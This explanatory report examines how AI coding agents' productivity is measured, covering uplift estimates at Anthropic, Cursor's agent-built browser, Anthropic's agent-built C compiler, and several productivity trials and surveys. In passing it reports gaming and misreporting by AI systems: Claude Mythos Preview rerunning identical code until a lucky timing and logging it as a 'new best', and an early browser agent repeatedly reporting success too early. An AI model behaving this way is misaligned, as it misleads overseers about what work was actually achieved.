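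Some of the new code may come from quick, low-value "Cadillac tasks". At METR, these included a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depended on one another. Value uplift could fall below 2 if AI made such work more than 20 times faster but the code was only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

Some work that people would otherwise have skipped is more valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so it was worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but probably far more than a diagram.

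Researchers may also spend their time badly. Kwa's equations assume that they divide it to get the most research done, but coding with an agent can be fun, and people misjudge how much it helps, as METR found in its trial. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as AI becomes more powerful, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Kwa concluded that value uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He noted that the uplift would be higher if AI also helped with other work. A 1.3-fold gain in that work would raise his basic figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

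Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought a twofold gain for an individual researcher was plausible but objected to relying so much on a single metric. He argued that if AI's code were 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it had very little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. Rush was also less sure than Kwa that it didn't matter which employees the average covered.

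Neither of them measured how wordy or useful Anthropic's code was, and their conclusions differ mostly because they guessed differently about those two things. Anthropic could check both by comparing code samples from before and after the increase.

### Why Anthropic said progress had not doubled

Anthropic sounds more cautious than Kwa in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to Kwa, the card says the company was "well short of" a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its overall pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy treats such a doubling as a warning sign that AI may have begun to accelerate its own development.

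The two statements are compatible because they measure different things. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on researchers, who need it to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is how much faster researchers work and K is the computing power available for experiments. If K stays the same, a value uplift of 2.83 makes progress only 1.77 times as fast. A doubling would need a value uplift of 3.52.

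The dates also differ. The system card came out in April, while the eightfold figure covers the second quarter. In the first quarter, code output was 5.8 times the old level. By Kwa's method, that implies a value uplift of 2.4 and progress about 1.6 times as fast.

The system card argues that doing individual tasks faster does not speed up research by the same factor, and it lists cases in which the model's work fell short. In one, after it had finished speeding up some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code until a timing came out well by chance. It recorded one such result as a "new best". Counting these experiments would overstate how much research the model did.

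The system card estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It admits that this is the hardest of its evidence to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

Outside researchers also dispute how large a productivity uplift researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the system card as saying that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. A staff survey put that uplift at about 4x, which implies a requirement of about 40x. Greenblatt estimates that about 5.3x would be enough, even after allowing for the third of AI progress he attributes to larger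 training runs. By his formula, 40x would make progress more than five times as fast.

If progress is proportional to a power of L, Anthropic's statement implies an exponent of about 0.19 (ln 2/ln 40), far below Greenblatt's 0.55. With that exponent, the survey's fourfold uplift would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has good evidence for such a low value.

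The choice matters a lot to anyone using code output as an early warning. In Kwa's simplest model, a value uplift of 5.3 corresponds to 28 times as much code as in 2024, and a value uplift of 40 corresponds to 1,600 times as much.

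## 2026: software said to have been built by AI agents

Early in 2026, Cursor published a web browser and Anthropic published a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Agents had written each of these large programs in a week or two. Both companies released the code and its history, so outsiders could check much more than they can when a company quotes AI's share of its private code. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used here, but newer projects raise the same question of who deserves credit for what.

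### Cursor's browser

The browser, FastRender, began as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published on 14 January, Lin reported that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week and written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. He described the goal as building a browser from scratch, but did not say how well the result worked or how to run it.

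Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further in a post on X, which nindalf quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Truell wrote that the browser had "3M+ lines of code across thousands of files" and that its rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture on the screen, was "from-scratch in Rust", a programming language. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post had over 6 million views. According to the headline of her Fortune article, the agents had worked "with no human help".

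The two Cursor figures for the size of the code differ by a factor of about three. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, put the code at about 1.6 million lines of Rust. The counts may differ because the code kept growing, or because some include outside code that the agents copied into the project.

### Did it compile?

Two days after Lin's article, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile the public code and got 34 errors. None of the 100 most recent commits compiled cleanly either, according to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). Cursor had not supplied build instructions or identified a version that worked. The programmer thought anyone claiming to have built a browser should at least show that it compiles and can display a trivial page.

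Lin, who posts on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the agents sometimes left the code incomplete for a while, including when he published the article. He then merged a newer version that fixed the build.

People still disagreed about the earlier versions. In a discussion that lumpa started, the software blogger Simon Willison said that the project could be built all along and that the agents had constantly compiled it. He thought failing automatic checks on GitHub had misled the critics. But embedding-shapes had also compiled the code directly, so those checks cannot explain the 34 errors.

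Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, suggests that each side was partly right. He writes that when every commit had to be correct, many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake and the whole system slowed down. He therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors, which left the shared code "perhaps rarely completely clean".

Lin puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits cover only six minutes of work, so finding no clean version among them is weak evidence that the browser had never compiled. This finding is better evidence that Cursor released the code without the final clean-up that Lin now recommends.

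It is also unclear who repaired the code. On Hacker News, embedding-shape, the same critic, noticed that the user names on the commits kept changing and suspected people had patched the browser by hand. In the replies to another comment by wilsonzlin, one reader found a repair commit that Cursor's agent had apparently helped make. Another said the odd-looking addresses usually come from a cloud computer where nobody has set a user name.

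The critic answered that one of the names, the default when a person logs in to such a computer, appeared only twice, compared with more than 3,700 times for the usual one. Two commits under a default name are weak evidence of a manual repair. Lin says the system recorded every agent message and command with a timestamp, so Cursor could settle the question with its logs.

### What the browser could do

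On 19 January, Willison followed Cursor's new build instructions and got a working browser window (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, although a closing quotation mark appeared several times. He found the result very impressive and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine.

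Lin demonstrated FastRender to Willison a few days later. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) describes pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub as usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because the agents were still writing the engine for it and had decided to leave it switched off.

"From-scratch" was the least accurate part of Truell's post. nindalf looked at the project's list of outside libraries and concluded that the browser was "just servo" with extra steps. Servo is an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started. nindalf's conclusion was also an exaggeration, since the agents had written a good deal of the project's engine. The table covers each component that Truell named, and its last column relies mostly on Lin's replies.

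| Part of the engine | Existing code it used | What the agents wrote |
|---|---|---|
| HTML parsing (reading the page) | Servo's parser | The model of the page that the browser builds from it |
| CSS cascade (deciding which styles apply) | Servo's code for reading styles and matching them to the page | The cascade itself |
| Layout | The Taffy library, for two common layout methods | Three other layout methods |
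| Text shaping | The HarfBuzz library | The rest of the text system |
| Paint | The Skia graphics library | The system that decides what to draw |
| JavaScript engine | Lin's own earlier parser, and QuickJS as a stopgap | The rest of the engine, switched off |

The developer of Taffy said in the discussion that the agents' own layout code looked similar but not identical to Servo's, though the developer had not compared them closely. Servo and the developer's browser engine could both lay out Google's home page better than FastRender did.

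Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves. He had told them to build a browser from scratch but had not specified which libraries they could use. One agent brought in QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs. Lin suggested that a "from scratch" browser could fairly use any library that other major browsers use, which would allow HarfBuzz and Skia. In a later run he listed the forbidden libraries, and he says this solved the problem.

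Other critics focused on the design. In the thread about the build errors, a browser developer agreed with Lin that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but called the result "a uniquely bad design". The drawing loop did not follow web standards, and the developer thought the code could never support a real browser engine.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The analysis did not test how well the browser displayed pages. The company sells the tool that produced these ratings.

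### The human part of FastRender

If Lin's account is right, the phrase "no human help" is accurate for the long run itself. He told Willison that people could stop a run but not steer it. But the Cursor team made many changes between runs.

Lin first asked one agent for a plan and then repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of the work and kept reporting success too early. He next let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, but they failed to release the file after claiming it, and 20 agents slowed to the speed of one to three. He settled on a system in which planning agents divide up the project and worker agents each complete one task in their own copy of the code.

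He also gave the agents the official web standards and pictures of correctly displayed pages to compare with their own output. When they spent too long on obscure features or ignored speed, he rewrote the instructions for the next run. Lin himself credits people with the project's "taste, judgement, and direction".

The agents still contributed a great deal, making the vast majority of the commits and deciding how to carry out thousands of tasks. Software Improvement Group estimated that people would need about 110 person-years to write this much Rust. But it based that estimate on the amount of code, and a basic browser turned out to need much less code.

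### One person, one agent and three days

Later in January, embedding-shape built a browser with a coding agent in response to Cursor's (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). embedding-shape set a limit of three days and ruled out third-party Rust libraries, but allowed common libraries that come with the operating system. The browser had to run on Windows, macOS and Linux. It came to about 20,000 lines of code, of which around 14,000 were for the engine and Linux support and the rest were for Windows and macOS.

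Willison tried the browser on his blog. Everything was in the right place, and the only fault he reported was a missing image. He had thought that building a browser would take a sophisticated system of many agents and millions of lines of code, but concluded that one agent "driven by a talented engineer" was enough for a solid basic version.

FastRender had about 80 times as many lines as embedding-shape's browser, by Willison's figures. Embedding-shape used OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.2, the same model that Truell credited for FastRender, so a better model does not explain the smaller line count. But the projects had different aims. Cursor's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and other parts of a full browser, and Lin mainly wanted to study how large groups of agents work together. Nobody appears to have tested both browsers on the same large set of pages.

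An experienced programmer wrote the requirements for the small browser and directed the agent over the three days, whereas nobody could redirect Cursor's agents during a run. The small browser therefore shows that building a basic browser does not take thousands of agents, but it does not show that one agent could have done it alone. Willison told Imustaskforhelp that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents were worthwhile.

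The small project also shows why logs matter when people assign credit. Its builder had put official web standards and a large set of browser tests in the project's folder, but said in an exchange with hedgehog that there was no sign in the session logs that the agent had ever seen them. Someone who looked only at the folder could assume that these files had guided the agent, but whatever it knew about web standards probably came from its training.

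### Anthropic's C compiler

On 5 February Anthropic published a compiler for C, the programming language in which most of the Linux operating system is written. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, reports that he set 16 agents to work on it, all running the model Claude Opus 4.6. He says they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

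The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It could also compile the video game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini used.

The press was more careful this time. InfoQ qualified the claim in its headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). In *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, Edwards (2026) wrote of "minimal supervision" and promised "key caveats" in the opening paragraph.

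Carlini's agents had no leader. Each one chose a task, created a small text file to show the others it had taken it, did the work and merged the result. A program then started a new session and the cycle repeated. Cursor had given up on a similar way of claiming tasks, but its agents all had to update one shared file instead of creating a separate file for each task.

Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. His part included the following:

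- He wrote the program that kept the agents running and let them share code.
- He set the goal and made some design decisions, such as the kind of internal representation the compiler should use.
- He found good test suites and wrote programs that checked whether well-known software compiled correctly.
- He watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.
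- He adapted the tests to Claude's weaknesses. Claude could not tell the time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.
- He gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

The $20,000 covers only the use of the model, not Carlini's time or his attempts at the same project with earlier models. He says the total was still a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

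### GCC as a reference

Carlini's most important aid was GCC, an established open-source C compiler. Early in the project, each agent could work on a different failing test. But the Linux kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

To solve this, Carlini wrote a test program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

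In the simplest case, one file is bad and each test halves the number of suspects. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* describes an outside test that involved 2,844 kernel files. Twelve halvings would be enough to find one bad file among them, since 2¹² is 4,096. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

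This method needs a compiler that already works. A team building the first compiler for a new language would have none to compare against, so the agents' success with Linux is weaker evidence of what they could do in that case.

### What the compiler still lacked

Carlini disclosed that Claude's compiler needed help from GCC on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on x86, and it allows only 32 kilobytes for this code. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it handed that step to GCC, which Carlini called cheating. The compiler did not need this help for the other two processor families.

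The agents had also started writing an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video. He tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

He also warned that the compiler produced slow programs, and outside tests found that their speed varied enormously. In harshanu.space's test, a set of operations in the database SQLite took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC's optimizations off, and over two hours, 737 times as long, when it was compiled with Claude's compiler. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, tested a smaller program that simulates a simple computer. Its output was correct, and it ran 12% faster than with unoptimized GCC but 2.76 times slower than with optimized GCC. Accurate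 figures from these tests can therefore give opposite impressions of the compiler.

The harshanu.space test also failed to produce a complete Linux kernel. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 files without reporting an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 errors. The tester may have used a different version or different settings from Carlini, so the failure does not refute his result, but it shows that outsiders could not rely on reproducing it.

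Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found another gap in the compiler, which handled rare features of C but accepted many invalid programs, such as ones that define the same variable twice in the same place. The post attributes this to Claude's training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The tests may also have contributed. If nearly all of them check that valid programs work, a compiler can pass 99% of them while rarely rejecting invalid programs.

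Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, read the code and reached a similar conclusion in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the project "real progress" and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but saw nothing new in the design. He thought several choices were made to pass the tests, and he doubted the compiler would work well on programs very different from those in the tests.

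### The "clean-room" dispute

Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while writing it. The term usually means that the programmers have never seen the source code of the software they are replacing, so nobody can accuse them of copying it.

A model cut off from the internet can still use code it saw in training. Lattner thinks Claude's training data clearly included GCC and LLVM, which Clang is built on, and writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He cites design ideas and names that LLVM developers would recognise at once, and mentions reports that some of the compiler's standard files closely resemble existing ones.

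Shared names and designs show that Claude knew LLVM, but a human expert might have chosen the same ones. To show copying, someone would have to compare the suspicious files with the originals line by line. Even without copying, the work would be "clean-room" in the usual sense only if Claude had never trained on the code of existing compilers, which is very unlikely.

Lattner rejects the further complaint that learning from earlier compilers makes the achievement worthless, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Whether such work is legally independent of earlier code is a separate question, which Willison raised about an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, an existing code library. Claude had very probably trained on the original, but Willison could not confirm this.

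### A web framework, a design tool and a viral post

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced vinext in February. It is a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare said vinext covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface and had cost about $1,100 in AI usage. AI wrote nearly all the code under the direction of one engineer. Vinext imitated the design of Next.js, took many of its tests from there, and relied on an existing tool called Vite for much of its underlying functionality.

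Vercel, the company behind Next.js, soon reported security flaws in vinext. As a competitor, it had a reason to look for them. The flaws do not contradict the 94% figure, because a feature can be present and pass its tests and still be unsafe.

The same month, OpenAI described a smaller project in which a Codex model worked for about 25 hours on a design tool and wrote some 30,000 lines of code. The model worked from a written specification and a plan divided into stages, each with its own checks. The length of the run shows that the model could stay on task for that long, but it is a poor measure of how much the model achieved, since a slower model would take longer to do the same work.

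The most widely shared anecdote of the winter came from Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google. In January, she wrote on X that Claude Code had taken an hour to generate what her team had built over the previous year, a system for coordinating agents. None of the software was published. She later clarified that the team had built several versions that year, each with its own drawbacks, and that she had given Claude the best of the surviving ideas, from which it produced a decent toy version.

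Her original post compared two different jobs. The team's year included finding out which ideas worked, while Claude was given a description of the ones that did. It would be fairer to compare Claude's time with the time an engineer would need to write the same toy version from the same description. The engineer would not need a year, though Claude might still be many times faster.

### Credit for tests, scaffolds and existing code

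Claude wrote close to 100% of the compiler's lines of code. There is no such percentage for the achievement as a whole, because the project needed both a capable model and good tests. If removing either one would have made the project fail, all the credit could be assigned to either.

It is more useful to change one factor and compare the results. Carlini had given the same task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The person and the goal stayed the same, so this is good evidence that better models made much of the difference. However, Carlini was also improving the tests, which could explain some of it. Running Opus 4.5 again with the final tests would separate the two effects.

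Lin's early failures suggest that the scaffold matters a lot. Opus 4.5 could write good code in small pieces but could not manage a whole browser by itself. Lin later changed both the model and the scaffold, so his project does not show which change helped more.

How much to subtract for other people's earlier work depends on the claim. Human programmers also use GCC's tests, the official web standards and libraries such as HarfBuzz, so these resources make little difference when comparing the agents' cost with a human team's. They do matter when the claim is that AI built something from scratch, and builders who say so need to list them.

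The scaffold is harder to classify. Carlini's system for running agents in parallel could serve many other projects, so the work of building it may become small per project. His method of checking the kernel against GCC was specific to compilers, so someone would have to invent a substitute for other kinds of software. Researchers have since proposed rules for recording this kind of help.

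## 2026: measuring productivity when few developers will work without AI

A randomized trial of an AI tool needs people who will do part of their work without it. METR had 16 such developers for its early-2025 trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, more developers were unwilling to give up AI for half their tasks, and the results became hard to interpret. Researchers have since tried surveys, agent transcripts, company records and new kinds of trial. Their estimates range from almost no gain to a factor of 13, partly because the studies measure different things.

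### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 open-source projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

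METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in completion time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| New | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the apparent gains. An 18% reduction in time would be a speed uplift of 1.22 (1/0.82).

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the trial's data an unreliable signal of how much AI tools now help. They think the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and get paid for them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks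 because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part, so the refusals are not a reliable measure of how much developers value AI. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

Some people repeated the first row of the table as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rightly objected, but overstated the problem by writing that developers "won't work without it", when 57 of them had agreed to do so. METR's own short summary was also more confident than its data justified. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", whereas the February post calls the same data very weak evidence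 for the size of any change.

### How missing tasks hide a speedup

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. A developer has ten tasks, and AI helps enormously with two of them:

| Tasks | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Well suited to AI | 2 | 10 | 1 |

All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 17.2 hours with it, a reduction of 52%. If the developer keeps the two that suit AI out of the trial, the other eight take 16 hours without AI and 15.2 with it, a reduction of only 5%. Random assignment cannot fix this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the eight tasks in the trial.

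A different error arises when developers drop tasks after random assignment, which makes the comparison unfair even for the tasks they submitted. Some participants in METR's trial were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks, and four ordinary tasks and one long one are randomly assigned to each group. The developer finishes every task in the AI group but abandons the long task in the other. The average is then 1.72 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, so AI appears to reduce the average time by 14% instead of 52%.

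An outside analysis of METR's published data weakly supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest. The evidence is weak because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks and leaned towards one with a larger contrast.

Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer runs three agents on separate tasks during the same hour, recording an hour for each task would count one hour of work as three. Recording 20 minutes for each would give the right total, but the developer would have to remember the overlap and divide the time sensibly.

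Even the finished work was not always comparable. Some developers told METR that their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI. A task that took the same time with AI but came with better tests would count as no gain.

METR considered several replacements. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none would stop them choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even fewer developers might agree to take part, and the estimates would be noisier. METR also considered surveys, records of ordinary work, and experiments in which everyone does the same task.

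### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Over a third were academics or PhD students (129) and a quarter were software engineers (87). The rest included 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median speed uplift they reported was 3. For value uplift, METR asked three different questions:

- How long would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
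- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers implied a value uplift of 1.4 to 2. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value in one month without it. But METR found a meaningful discrepancy between people's answers to these two questions, which suggests that they find it hard to imagine their work without AI.

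The speed figure was unsurprisingly higher than the value figure. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the academic's work and the website hardly matters, the speed uplift is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9. METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found.

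METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI is most valuable. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's answers are closer to the truth.

METR looked closely at the responses of the seven people who gave answers of at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. Two had public output that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of the agents' abilities. In another case the agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

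The only two extreme claims that anyone could compare with actual output were exaggerated, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens. METR was also judging only what outsiders could see, and some of the valuable work may have been private.

The respondents also aren't typical of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while the response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

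Nobody knows how far to adjust developers' answers, since developers overestimated AI's help in METR's first trial but underestimated it in the 2022 Copilot exercise.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This seems broadly consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because employers receive much of the value of their employees' work and because an AI model guessed the salaries. METR suggests a stricter test in which some respondents would actually lose access for a month.

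### Estimates from agent transcripts

Transcripts record what people asked an agent to do and what it did, so researchers can study ordinary work without asking anyone to stop using AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January. She divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI:

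1. One AI model summarised each transcript, keeping the changes to the code.
2. A second model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. It left out failed requests and the work of setting up agents.
3. Deng estimated the time each person had spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If they were using several agents in the same period, she counted it once.

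The time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, and there are good reasons to think they overstate it.

The model's estimates were usually higher than people's. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates and found they were typically within a factor of two or three. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, each person's answer was below her central estimate for them.

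Much of the work might also never have happened without AI. In one person's sample of eight merged changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent, such as meetings, which AI may not speed up.

Deng's way of counting time may add to the error. When a person sends a request and then reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, Deng counts some of the work without recording the time it took.

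The person with a factor of 13 ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so Deng's analysis raises the possibility that the trials missed gains from working in parallel. But the extra tasks may have been less valuable, and seven people are too few to separate the effect of this habit from other differences between them.

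Epoch AI applied a similar method to public code by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. It added up the estimated time each person's merged changes would have taken without AI. One day's work came to at least 24 hours on 1.0% of contributor-days in the last quarter of 2025, and on 8.2% between April and mid-June 2026.

AI doesn't necessarily explain every day on which someone appears to have done 24 hours of work, because Epoch AI inferred working days from the dates on which people saved their changes. If someone worked for four days and saved everything on the last one, all the hours would fall on that day. This problem presumably existed in 2025 too, so the rise in 2026 is more informative than the level.

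### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Companies can compare employees who adopt a tool with those who do not, without taking it away from anyone. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, made this comparison at Microsoft, where they work. They studied Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typing in a text window.

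The main estimate covers engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 and had regularly merged code before that. To estimate how much these adopters would have merged without the tools, the researchers randomly split a sample of engineers who never used either one into ten groups, and modelled how the adopters' output had tracked the groups' output over the previous 15 months. They then used the model to project the adopters' output to 29 April.

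The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than projected, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain therefore lasted longer than a brief burst of enthusiasm would, although four months is too short to reveal a slower decline.

This was not a randomized trial, so the early adopters may have differed from their colleagues. To test for this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The change was -1.1%, with an interval of -10.6% to +8.6%, so the adopters do not seem to have been pulling ahead already. The test cannot rule out that some engineers started using an agent in January because they were about to begin a busy project.

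Engineers also merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used it on five or more, than in their own weeks without any use. A heavy week of coding would increase both tool use and pull requests, so the researchers treat this as an association, not proof of cause.

The researchers also found a larger gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI (24.9%) than in weeks when they used Claude Code (11.4%). Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and the researchers disclose this interest. They suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work, in which case the figures do not show which tool is better.

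A merged pull request is evidence that someone finished a change and the project accepted it, so counting merged pull requests is a better measure than counting lines typed or suggestions accepted. But a one-word correction counts the same as a month's work on a new feature, and the total rises if people split their work into smaller pieces. The count also doesn't show how many hours people worked, whether the code will cause problems later, or whether anyone needed it.

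Microsoft engineers had already been using Copilot's autocomplete and chat for years, so the 24% gain comes from adding command-line agents, not from AI as a whole.

### From merged code to finished software

Two larger studies also tracked what happened after the extra code was written. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, almost the same increase as at Microsoft. However, firms did not resolve significantly more issues, which are planned pieces of work that count as resolved once the code is in use. The data rule out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%.

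Code review seems to have been a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the issues should have taken to resolve, which suggests that the firms weren't taking on bigger issues, which would have hidden a real gain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete and agents, including agents that work unattended.

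| What the researchers counted | Output relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same developers could therefore claim a 17-fold gain or a 30% gain, depending on what they counted. Releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain more improvements than before. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, without any increase in their total use during the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

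They explain the pattern by estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. Kwa thought even 0.3 was implausibly low for Anthropic's researchers. But his figure describes how easily code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work, while theirs describes the steps between writing code and releasing it, so both could be right.

### Trials that let everyone use AI

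Another way around the refusals is to compare people who have different AI tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same job, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

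The pilot's design prevented participants from withholding tasks and didn't require anyone to work without AI. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added. The task also had a clear numerical goal, which makes it easy for a model to check its own progress. The speedup may be smaller in research where improvement is harder to judge.

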